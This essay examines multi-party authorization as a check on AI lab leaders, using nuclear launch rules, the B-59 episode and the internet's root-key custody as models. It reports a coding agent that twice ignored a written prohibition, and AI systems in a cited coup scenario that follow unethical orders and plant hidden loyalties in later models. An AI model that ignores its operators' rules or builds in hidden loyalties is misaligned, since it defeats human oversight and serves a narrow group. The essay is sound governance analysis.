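# Multi-party authorization as a human check on AI labs

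## What multi-party authorization is and why a lab's staff matter to it

Multi-party authorization is a rule that an action cannot proceed until a set number of people have approved it. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, hospitals for some dangerous drugs, and the operators of cryptographic systems for their most valuable keys. The best-known version is the two-person rule, which requires two people to both be present or both act.

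Some proposals would apply multi-party authorization to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several people would have to agree before a lab could start a large training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a model), open its model weights or deploy a model to users. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model.

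Such rules can guard against mistakes and theft at an AI lab, as they do in a hospital or a bank. They could also restrain the lab's leadership, meaning the chief executive, founders and senior executives who direct it. Leaders depend on employees to carry out their decisions, and employees sometimes refuse. As AI systems take over research and engineering, leaders may need those employees less, so the risk of refusal would restrain them less. A formal approval rule might then replace some of that restraint, provided leaders cannot bypass it.

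### The parts of a rule

A multi-party authorization rule consists of an action that requires approval, a set of approvers, a required number of approvals, a way to enforce the rule and, nearly always, a way to override it.

The gated action is whatever the rule blocks until it is approved. A rule on "large" training runs must state a size, and a team can then avoid the rule by splitting one run into several smaller ones, or by training an old model further instead of starting a new one. Someone also has to decide whether a given run falls under the rule, and if that person is the requester, the rule covers only the runs they choose to submit.

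The approvers are the people whose consent the rule requires. Their value depends on their independence from the requester, meaning their ability to judge and refuse a request without relying on the requester for facts, pay, appointment or protection. An engineer who reviews requests to copy the weights may be independent of a colleague who makes one but not of the chief executive.

Many rules require only some of the approvers to agree. Under a k-of-n rule, an action may proceed once any k of n named approvers consent, so blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. With five approvers and three approvals required, any three people can authorise the action and any three can block it. If the rule requires only two approvals, blocking takes four refusals. If it requires all five, each approver has a veto. A small k lets the organisation keep working when an approver is ill or unreachable, but it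 also lets a requester go from one approver to the next until enough of them agree. Giving each approver a veto prevents this, but it also lets one stubborn or absent person hold everything up.

In an asymmetric form of multi-party authorization, several people must agree before an action begins, but any one of them can halt it afterwards. This gives approvers more power than a veto at the start, which they lose once they say yes. A training run lasts long enough for new facts to emerge, so someone who consented in the first week may have good reason to withdraw in the fifth. The arrangement works only if restarting also takes the full number of approvals. If the requester can restart alone, a halt only delays the action. The power to halt is also useless for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

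An organization can enforce multi-party authorization by policy or by machine. A policy forbids people from going ahead alone, but someone with the right access still could. Machine enforcement prevents this, for example with a safe that has two locks, or with a cryptographic key divided among several holders so that none of them can use it alone (split-key custody).

A recent commitment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of enforcement by policy, although it involves a waiting period and no approvers. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt.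 Its author gives his coding agents a written list of prohibitions, and an agent twice ignored one that was in capital letters. He compares written rules to requests and checks in code to laws.

That contrast is slightly overstated, because people configure machines, and whoever administers a lock can usually change it. When a machine enforces a rule, the concern shifts from the person who may act to the person who may alter the machine, who in a company generally answers to the executives.

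An override is a lawful or practical way to take the action without the required approvals. Designers write lawful overrides into a rule for emergencies or in case too few approvers remain. Practical overrides, such as a spare copy of the weights or an administrator's password, are often accidental. A leader may also have the power to replace an approver with a more compliant one. This has the same effect as an override even though every required approval is still given, and nobody would discover it by reading the rule.

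### Mistakes, insiders and leaders

Multi-party authorization can be used to catch mistakes, stop a lone insider, or restrain leadership. People often conflate these purposes, though each requires something very different from the approvers.

To catch a mistake, an approver needs competence, time and a chance to check the facts independently. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses one faulty request in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same faulty request about one time in a hundred. If both rely on a summary written by the requester, they will tend to miss the same things, and the rate rises towards one in ten. In a correlated failure like this, approvers err or give in together because of something they share, such as an employer or a source of information. Sharing a boss does little harm when the aim is to catch mistakes, since the boss usually wants them caught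 too.

Stopping a lone insider, such as an engineer bribed to copy the weights, requires less judgment from the approver, so almost any honest colleague can fill that role. The system must prevent the insider from acting alone and from forging or borrowing the other approval. The insider then has to find an accomplice and risk being exposed while looking for one.

Restraining leadership is harder, because the person whom the rule should restrain also hires, pays and can dismiss the approvers. If a lab requires two engineers to each turn a key before anyone can open the weights, the rule prevents mistakes and would hinder a thief. But if the chief executive asks both engineers to turn their keys for a project he does not explain, and they do, everyone has followed the rule and it has not restrained him. Even a long record of catching errors and thieves would have been no reason to expect the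 rule to restrain him.

### Leaders' need for staff as a check

Leaders have always been restrained by the people they depend on, as well as by formal rules. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power over a state, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this dependence spreads power through a society. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and the researchers regard human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history.

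Advanced AI would remove the check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, whereas developers could make an AI workforce loyal to one person or a small group. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI lab builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow instructions as long as they are legal. Some engineers ask for further ethical constraints, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then comply with unethical but legal instructions, possibly including one to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models.

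Access to the models could narrow in the same way. Researchers at a lab now need its strongest models, so a fair number of people know what those models can do. Forethought argues that once AI can do the research, senior leaders might be the only people with access, and a small group could develop stronger models without involving other people.

The argument applies only to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, which is well beyond the systems of 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect such systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make them obey the law as well as the leader. If AI systems reliably refused improper orders, as the report recommends, part of the check would survive without the staff. But they worry that leaders have strong incentives to ask for obedience, and that it is hard to specify what a system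 should do when laws, instructions and ethics conflict.

Employees can check a lab today by resigning, leaking or refusing to cooperate, but they often act alone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary credits the departure with driving a wave of anxiety about AI, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging a slower pace of development. The episode shows that one employee can draw a great deal of attention, but it doesn't establish whether one employee could have stopped a particular training run. Staff who act together have more leverage, but only while the lab cannot run without them.

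A lab that needs hundreds of engineers for a training run needs their cooperation whether or not a rule requires it. Multi-party authorization creates this need artificially by requiring the leader to obtain k consents, even from people whose labour he no longer needs. Automation therefore makes the formal rule more important. It also leaves fewer suitable approvers, because the residual staff, the people still employed after AI systems do most of the research and engineering, may be few and may depend heavily on the leaders they are meant to check.

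### How far automation has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated at a level where AI collaborates or leads, but no measured area had reached AL5.

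The 26% is thus a share of supervised work, and it does not show how many people the lab could do without. Anthropic also measured the figure itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the field lacks a standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

Figures from the same disclosure show how little of this activity people review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and, across more than a billion decisions, blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week went to humans. No group of people could approve that many actions one by one, so multi-party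 authorization can gate only large, infrequent actions. The obvious candidates are training runs, weight access and deployments.

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this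 would soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed a further conclusion, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (reply reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them around 12 times as productive. A twelvefold gain in each worker's productivity is not the same measure as a twofold gain in the pace of progress, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that staff overestimate the help or that much of it goes into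 less important work.

On 10 November Anthropic went further than it had in September, telling investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

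Automation has not so far shrunk Anthropic's workforce. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's filing for a stock-market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at more than 90%, yet headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. The same filing states that the value of internal Claude use passed monthly personnel expenses in April. That comparison resembles the capital share of research spending, one of the metrics that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for tracking automation. But Anthropic valued the usage at the prices it charges customers and left stock-based pay out of the personnel costs, so the comparison is a poor guide to what the lab spends on machines and on people.

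As the staff has grown, its mix has shifted away from junior people. An internal Anthropic study of October 2026, which the Russian site iXBT summarises in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), found that the share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic was also growing fast and reorganising, so the study cannot establish that AI caused the fall. It also found that in some teams, reading everything that interactive Claude sessions produced could take more than half the working week. Staff on those teams are likely to rely on summaries, which makes it harder for them to judge independently what they are asked to approve.

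A lab with only a small remaining staff is still a forecast. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Anthropic described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while humans kept control of direction, and that it saw itself on that path. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation relies on a company's ratings of its own work, and a few months of fast growth are a weak basis for predicting a date.

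### Two questions for every case

An authorization rule can restrain a lab's leaders only if it binds them and the approvers can refuse. Whether it binds them depends on whether the leaders' own requests need approval, who can override the rule, and who can alter the system that enforces it or replace the approvers. Whether the approvers can refuse depends on what they know beyond what the requester tells them, who appoints and pays them, and what happened to the last person who refused. A rule requiring two signatures doesn't restrain a chief executive who can always get them from two subordinates. Nor does it restrain one who can declare an emergency and go ahead without the approvers, however willing they are to refuse.

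## The nuclear two-person rule and the president's sole authority

The United States applies a two-person rule to almost everyone who handles a nuclear weapon, but not to the president, who alone can order its use. Over several decades the armed forces have added screening, coded locks and inspections to the rule, but none of these limits what the president may order.

### Two people at the weapon

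The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last changed in 2021) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must understand the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step, so a second person who merely watches does not satisfy the rule. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* also requires both people to be trained in nuclear safety and specifically assigned to the task. The Air Force counts it as a violation whenever someone alone in a restricted area called a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if there is no proof that the person did so or intended to.

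People who handle the weapons or control access to them must also meet the standards of a personnel reliability programme. The same standards apply to anyone with access to the sealed authenticators, the coded materials that crews use to check whether an order is genuine.

Coded locks guard against two people who conspire. Warheads usually contain a device such as a permissive action link, which keeps the arming circuits disabled until someone enters the right code. Intercontinental missiles also need a code before launch. Crews receive the codes with the order, so they should be unable to fire without an order unless they already know the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claims in a paper on Princeton University's website that before 1977 the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The Air Force disputes this.

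The people who operate the weapons cannot loosen the rule themselves. According to the Department of Defense, each military service may set stricter limits but may not change the safety rules on its own. Inspectors normally visit every unit that stores, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least once every two years, and a separate defence agency oversees some of those inspections.

In an emergency, crews may depart from the two-person rule and most other safety rules, for example to rescue a weapon from a fire. Even then, they may never fire or release a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

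### How a crew launches a Minuteman missile

Pairs of officers in underground capsules control Minuteman missiles, which stand in underground silos some distance away. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) writes that the president's decision normally goes to the Pentagon war room, where staff turn it into a launch order containing authentication and unlock codes and send it directly to the crews who will fire. The two officers in a capsule check that the order is authentic, enter the unlock code and turn their keys together. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the designers placed the keys too far apart for one person to turn both within the time allowed.

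Five capsules control the 50 missiles of a Minuteman squadron, and crews in two of them must normally turn their keys to launch. This 2-of-5 rule makes it very hard for one rogue crew to start a war. It is almost as hard for a few reluctant crews to prevent one, because if three refused a genuine order, the other two could still fire all 50 missiles.

The officers in the launch capsule check only whether the message is genuine and whether they are following the procedure. They know nothing about the reasons for the order beyond what the message contains. An approver at a lab would be in the same position if all their facts came from the requester.

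### One person gives the order

Presidential control began as a limit on the armed forces. The Republic of Agora (2025) traces it to 1945, when Harry Truman forbade the military to drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the National Security Council formalized the policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024 that the president is the sole authority. In a recent poll that the federation cites, 61% of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

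The president is expected to consult. If warning systems detected an attack, he would join an emergency call with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would describe the threat and his options, and he would then identify himself with codes from a card he carries. But the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, explains that he does not need anyone's agreement and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him.

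The two-person rule cannot fill this gap, because it is meant to stop unauthorized acts. The Defense Department's safety standards call for measures against deliberate launches, except in carrying out war orders or "when directed by competent authority". A genuine order from the president is authorized by definition. Blair similarly writes that the command system is designed to enable a quick launch, not to block one.

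Military law offers a narrow exception. Officers must refuse illegal orders, but according to Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 20*, they may disregard an order only if it is unambiguously illegal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch order, has written that members of the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal. Consultation would help if the president had overlooked a legal problem, but much less if he had already made up his mind.

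### Attempts to add a check from below

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, encountered this limit in 1973 while training as a missile launch officer. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

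The Air Force took Hering off missile training. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his military career ended. He had asked how an officer could tell whether to obey an order, but had not refused one. Ron Rosenbaum, who dedicated a book to him, argues in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that his question has no good answer. The decision was consistent from the Air Force's side, because a missile force would be unreliable if each crew assessed the president's state of mind. But anyone in training at the time could see that he had lost his career for asking.

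Senior officials have had more room to act. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. The story depends on press reports and Schlesinger's later recollections, so it is hard to establish exactly what he told them. Blair names Schlesinger as a leader of a "cabal" of senior officials that also included Henry Kissinger and Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig.

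*Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, gives a similar account of General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It reports that in January 2021 he gathered officers from the Pentagon's command centre and told them to involve him if a launch order came. Milley described a more modest role in a memorandum he gave Congress that September. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, he placed himself in the "chain of communication" and outside the chain of command. The chairman would help authenticate an order and make sure the president understood its implications.

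If Milley was only reminding officers of the procedure, he added no check. If he meant them to hold an order until he agreed, he was claiming a veto he did not legally have. Either way, the arrangement depended on who held Milley's office and on whether other officers would cooperate. A president who suspected it could have called a lower-ranking officer. In April 2026, social media posts alleged that a general had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that the claim was unverified and denied, and that no officer holds a formal veto.

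### A proposal to certify the order

In November 2017 the Senate held the first congressional hearing in 41 years on changing the president's launch authority. A senator asked Kehler what would happen if a president ignored legal advice that a strike was unlawful. Kehler replied that he would say he was not ready to proceed. Asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

That week Betts and Waxman (2017), two Columbia University professors, outlined a formal second step in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, and they developed it in *President and Bomb* (2018). Before the United States could use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal, or at least that someone had properly reviewed its legality. Retaliation against a nuclear attack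 would need neither certification.

Each official would have a narrow veto, because an order would need both certificates. An attorney general who thought a strike lawful but disastrous would have no formal ground for withholding one. Betts and Waxman place more weight on the delay and deliberation the procedure would force. They call the present system of optional consultation a speed bump and want a circuit breaker instead. The delay could give the cabinet time to remove an irrational president under the 25th Amendment. They also think a missing certificate would give lower-ranking officers the confidence to resist. A refusal like the one Kehler imagined would then have a legal basis.

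The plan's weak point is the certifiers' independence, because the president appoints both of them and can dismiss them. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order that evening. The refusals did Nixon great political damage, but they did not save the prosecutor's job. Betts and Waxman would allow alternates to certify when the main officials could not. That is sensible if the attorney general is unreachable, but it would also make it easier for a president to find someone willing to certify.

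The procedure might not bind the president either. If he created it by executive order, he could waive it, although Betts and Waxman expect that undoing it quickly would alarm people inside the government. If Congress created it by law, he might declare the law unconstitutional and ignore it, and courts have tended to avoid disputes over war powers.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 uses a simpler version of the idea. Within the seven days before a first strike, the secretary of defense would have to certify to congressional leaders that the president's decision was valid and legal. The bill makes some exceptions, and the secretary is the only certifier and can be replaced by the president.

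### The case against a second approver

The most familiar objection to requiring a second approver is the delay it could cause. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about half that time. Detecting the attack and transmitting orders would take some of those minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Waiting for a second approver who was asleep, unreachable or undecided could use up all of that time.

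Deterrence also depends partly on the president's ability to order a launch quickly. An enemy might be more tempted to try a surprise attack if it believed the attack would leave American officials arguing. Defenders of the present system add that being able to launch quickly gives the president flexibility, since he can still choose to wait. Critics reply that early-warning systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War, and that a president with only minutes to decide could start a war by mistake.

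The third objection is civilian control, since a general with a veto would be an unelected officer who could overrule an elected president. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted major changes to the launch procedure but approved of how it keeps the decision out of military hands. Betts and Waxman share this concern, which is partly why they choose civilian certifiers. They also think it is dangerous for officers to refuse a launch order on their own judgment, even though some people would welcome it. Opponents also argue that Congress cannot constitutionally put conditions on the commander in chief's orders. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, reviews the certification plan alongside bills that would require a declaration of war before first use, and concludes that the president's command should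 not be limited.

The argument from speed is strong for retaliation but weak for most first strikes, which a president would consider over hours or days. The hard case is pre-emption, where the president believes an enemy is about to launch and that striking first could save many lives. Betts and Waxman admit that certification could cause a problem in that case. They would rather prepare conventional forces for a pre-emptive strike, even with a higher chance of missing some enemy weapons, than risk an unnecessary nuclear war. The strength of their argument depends on how often warnings of an imminent attack are right, and nobody has good evidence on that.

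War on the Rocks reports that almost all other nuclear states claim to have some version of the two-person rule, and that many give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff. These officials may still not have the power to refuse.

The United States has a stronger form of shared control with some of its NATO allies. American units keep custody of bombs that allied aircraft would carry. According to the Department of Defense, the American unit hands over a weapon only after receiving valid orders through both the American and the NATO chains of command. An allied government needs American consent to use the weapon, and American officials cannot dismiss that government's pilots for refusing to fly. But the president could still use American aircraft if the ally refused.

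The US president still has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Members of the 2025–26 Congress introduced several bills to restrict first use or require notice of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026, updated 19 November) covers hotlines, launch notifications and talks with Russia and China. None of the congressional measures it lists would change who can order a launch.

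### When several checks miss the same thing

Crews and handlers who work under multiple checks can still make the same mistake. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for transfer to a base in Louisiana. All 12 should have been unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana the next day. It stood there for hours more before a ground crew noticed the warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

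The Air Force's investigation found that staff in the storage area did not examine the missiles properly, the crew who collected them did not verify what they were carrying, and the control centre did not check its records. Before take-off, the aircraft's radar navigator checked the missiles on only one side, which really were unarmed. Any one of these checks could have caught the error, but everyone believed the missiles were unarmed and probably assumed that someone earlier had confirmed it. Multiplying the error rates of the separate checks would therefore have greatly overstated their combined reliability.

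The political scientist Scott Sagan had described this danger three years earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argued that adding guards could reduce security. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) recommends the paper and sets out its three reasons.

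Sagan's first reason is common-mode, or correlated, failure, which here also covers cases where an added safeguard causes the failure. An extra guard, for instance, may turn out to be a thief with better access than an outsider. The second is social shirking, in which people take less care when they believe others are also responsible. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks. A lab that trusted its approval process might, for example, begin a more dangerous training run than it would otherwise consider.

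Minot fits the first two reasons quite well, though the investigation blamed a general decline in standards, which could have produced the same failures without any shirking. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its operators added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the effect worse, but overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. A simulation can show only that the argument is consistent with its assumptions, not how often real guards behave this way.

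Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the mechanisms and suggests others, such as that guards may stop feeling like valued members of a team. But he points out that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that these arguments establish only that planners should think carefully about the number. The Defense Department's own rule fits this view, since it requires at least two people for an operation but keeps the total to the minimum the work needs.

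### An officer the captain could not command

The best-known refusal to use a nuclear weapon took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to try to force the submarine, which carried one nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside had passed 50°C, and the crew had reason to think war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans.

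Savitsky did not fire the torpedo. In the popular account, a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent and persuaded Savitsky to surface, but it is uncertain whether Savitsky needed that consent. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual version, in which each submarine needed all three senior officers to agree before firing, but notes that the details are controversial. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives a different rule, under which the other submarines needed two officers to agree and only B-59 needed three.

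In Orlov's recollection, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and then decides to surface. This could describe a captain who lacked the agreement he needed to fire or one who took good advice. The National Security Archive, which published the translation, calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial. Arkhipov himself spoke about the voyage at a conference in 1997 but did not discuss the torpedo or his own part in the decision. After comparing Orlov's story with those of two other men aboard, Peace News concludes that Savitsky did order the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind, and that Arkhipov probably had an important part in this.

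Arkhipov's position aboard is clearer than the rule. He was a senior officer of the flotilla and was travelling on Savitsky's submarine. National Geographic describes him as Savitsky's equal and Peace News as his superior. Either way, he could contradict the captain without disobeying him, and the captain had little power over his career. Hering was a trainee asking a question of the institution that employed him, and he had no such protection.

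In other respects Arkhipov was not independent. He was in the same heat, heard the same explosions and had no more information from Moscow than Savitsky. The Past reports that two of the three senior officers favoured firing. If so, a 2-of-3 rule would have allowed the launch, and Arkhipov's refusal mattered only because the decision had to be unanimous. One disputed episode, remembered because it ended well, cannot establish how often an officer of equal rank would refuse. But it suggests that an approver of equal standing is valuable, possibly more so than extra approvers who would have deferred to the captain.

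### What a lab would be copying

An AI lab that required two engineers to approve each copy of its model weights would be copying the nuclear rules for handling weapons and carrying out launch orders. The engineers would have the role of the launch officers, and the chief executive would have the role of the president. Engineers who asked why the chief executive wanted a copy might lose their jobs, as Hering did.

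Those rules are still worth borrowing to guard against mistakes and theft. A lab could require that its approvers understand the task, and could stop the teams that use the weights from changing the access rules. It could also list the actions that an emergency never excuses. The reliability programme is a more doubtful model, because in a missile crew being reliable means being willing to carry out a valid order. A lab that selected its approvers this way would get people unlikely to refuse its leaders.

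To restrain leadership, a lab would have to build something like the certification that Betts and Waxman proposed and the United States has not adopted. The main objections to it in the United States apply only weakly to a lab. Labs plan training runs well in advance, and the runs take weeks or months, so a few days of review would rarely matter as much as ten minutes would during a missile attack. A lab might need to act within minutes to stop a dangerous system, but it can let anyone halt a run without approval. Delay is a disadvantage when labs compete, but a lab that waits a week can still respond to its competitors. A second approver at a company also wouldn't be overruling an elected official.

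Under certification, the person giving an order at a lab could also replace anyone who refused to certify it, just as Nixon could replace each of his three officials. The NATO arrangement and Arkhipov's place aboard B-59 are better models in this respect, because the person asking for consent did not control the career of the person who could refuse it.

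## Split-key custody: the internet's root key and cryptocurrency signers

Split-key custody makes approvers' consent technically necessary. The key won't work until enough of its holders take part, even if a superior orders its use. Since 2010 ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has shared control of the internet's root key with people it does not employ. Two cryptocurrency services, Ronin and Multichain, also divided control among several signers, but at Ronin, and reportedly at Multichain, one party could supply every required signature.

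### Dividing a secret into shares

If a key is cut into pieces, losing one piece destroys the key, and each piece reveals part of it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a method that avoids both problems by hiding the secret in the equation of a line or curve and giving each holder one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and the holders receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

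- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The first and third holders can recover the secret from their shares, 10 and 5. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. That change takes two steps, so the slope is 6 / 2 = 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The share 10 could come from a secret of 0 and a slope of 10, or from a secret of 1 and a slope of 9. For every possible secret s from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits, 10 − s. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power will narrow them down.

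A threshold of three needs a parabola instead of a line. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1, because it takes k points to determine such a curve. Real systems use a prime vastly larger than 11 so that nobody can find the secret by guessing.

Shamir intended his scheme for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". His example is a company whose executives carry cards, any three of which can sign a cheque, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. But he also points out that the company could give its president three shares, and the president could then sign alone. The threshold would still be three, because the mathematics works the same whether three people hold the shares or one person does.

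The scheme protects a key only while it is stored. The dealer who splits the key has access to all of it, as does any machine that later reassembles it. This is a problem for model weights because a computer needs them in usable form to run the model. Some systems avoid reassembly by giving each signer a separate key and counting signatures, or by having the signers' machines jointly compute a single signature.

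### Who holds the internet's root key

When someone enters a web address, the domain name system supplies the numerical address of the right computer. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to these answers so computers can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain that ends in a single key, the root key-signing key. Anyone who secretly used this key could help make false answers look genuine almost anywhere.

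PTI, an ICANN affiliate, manages the root key as part of the IANA functions. It keeps the key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. About four times a year, staff and outside representatives meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. They activate a module and use it to sign the working keys that will protect the root zone, the top level of the domain name system, for the next quarter.

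IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active representatives by name and country. Seven cryptographic officers serve each of the two sites, and another seven people hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster. The Culpeper officers come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Twelve more people are in reserve.

Activating the hardware takes three of a site's seven officers. If every module failed, staff would restore the root key from an encrypted backup, which five of the seven recovery holders would have to unlock by combining their shares. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets both thresholds and requires the holders to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Blocking a ceremony at one site would take refusals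 from five officers, while blocking a recovery would take refusals from three recovery holders.

Each officer's smart card, which helps activate the hardware, stays in a personal deposit box inside a safe at the site. In the mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Eklund-Löwinder (2020) explained that opening a box takes two keys, one held by the officer and one by the ICANN employee who runs the ceremony, so neither can normally reach a card without the other. The cards also have a PIN, 11223344, but it protects nothing, and IANA prints it in the policy.

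An officer would lose little by refusing. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, officers are volunteers who may claim travel costs and a stipend. Most of their income and standing comes from elsewhere. Eklund-Löwinder, for example, was an officer for 12 years while she worked in Sweden, in the later years as head of information security at a foundation there.

However, the operator selects and screens the representatives, may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire anyone who has served more than five years. It replaces at most one long-serving officer per ceremony, which would slow any attempt to fill the group with compliant people. But that limit is the operator's own policy, which it can change.

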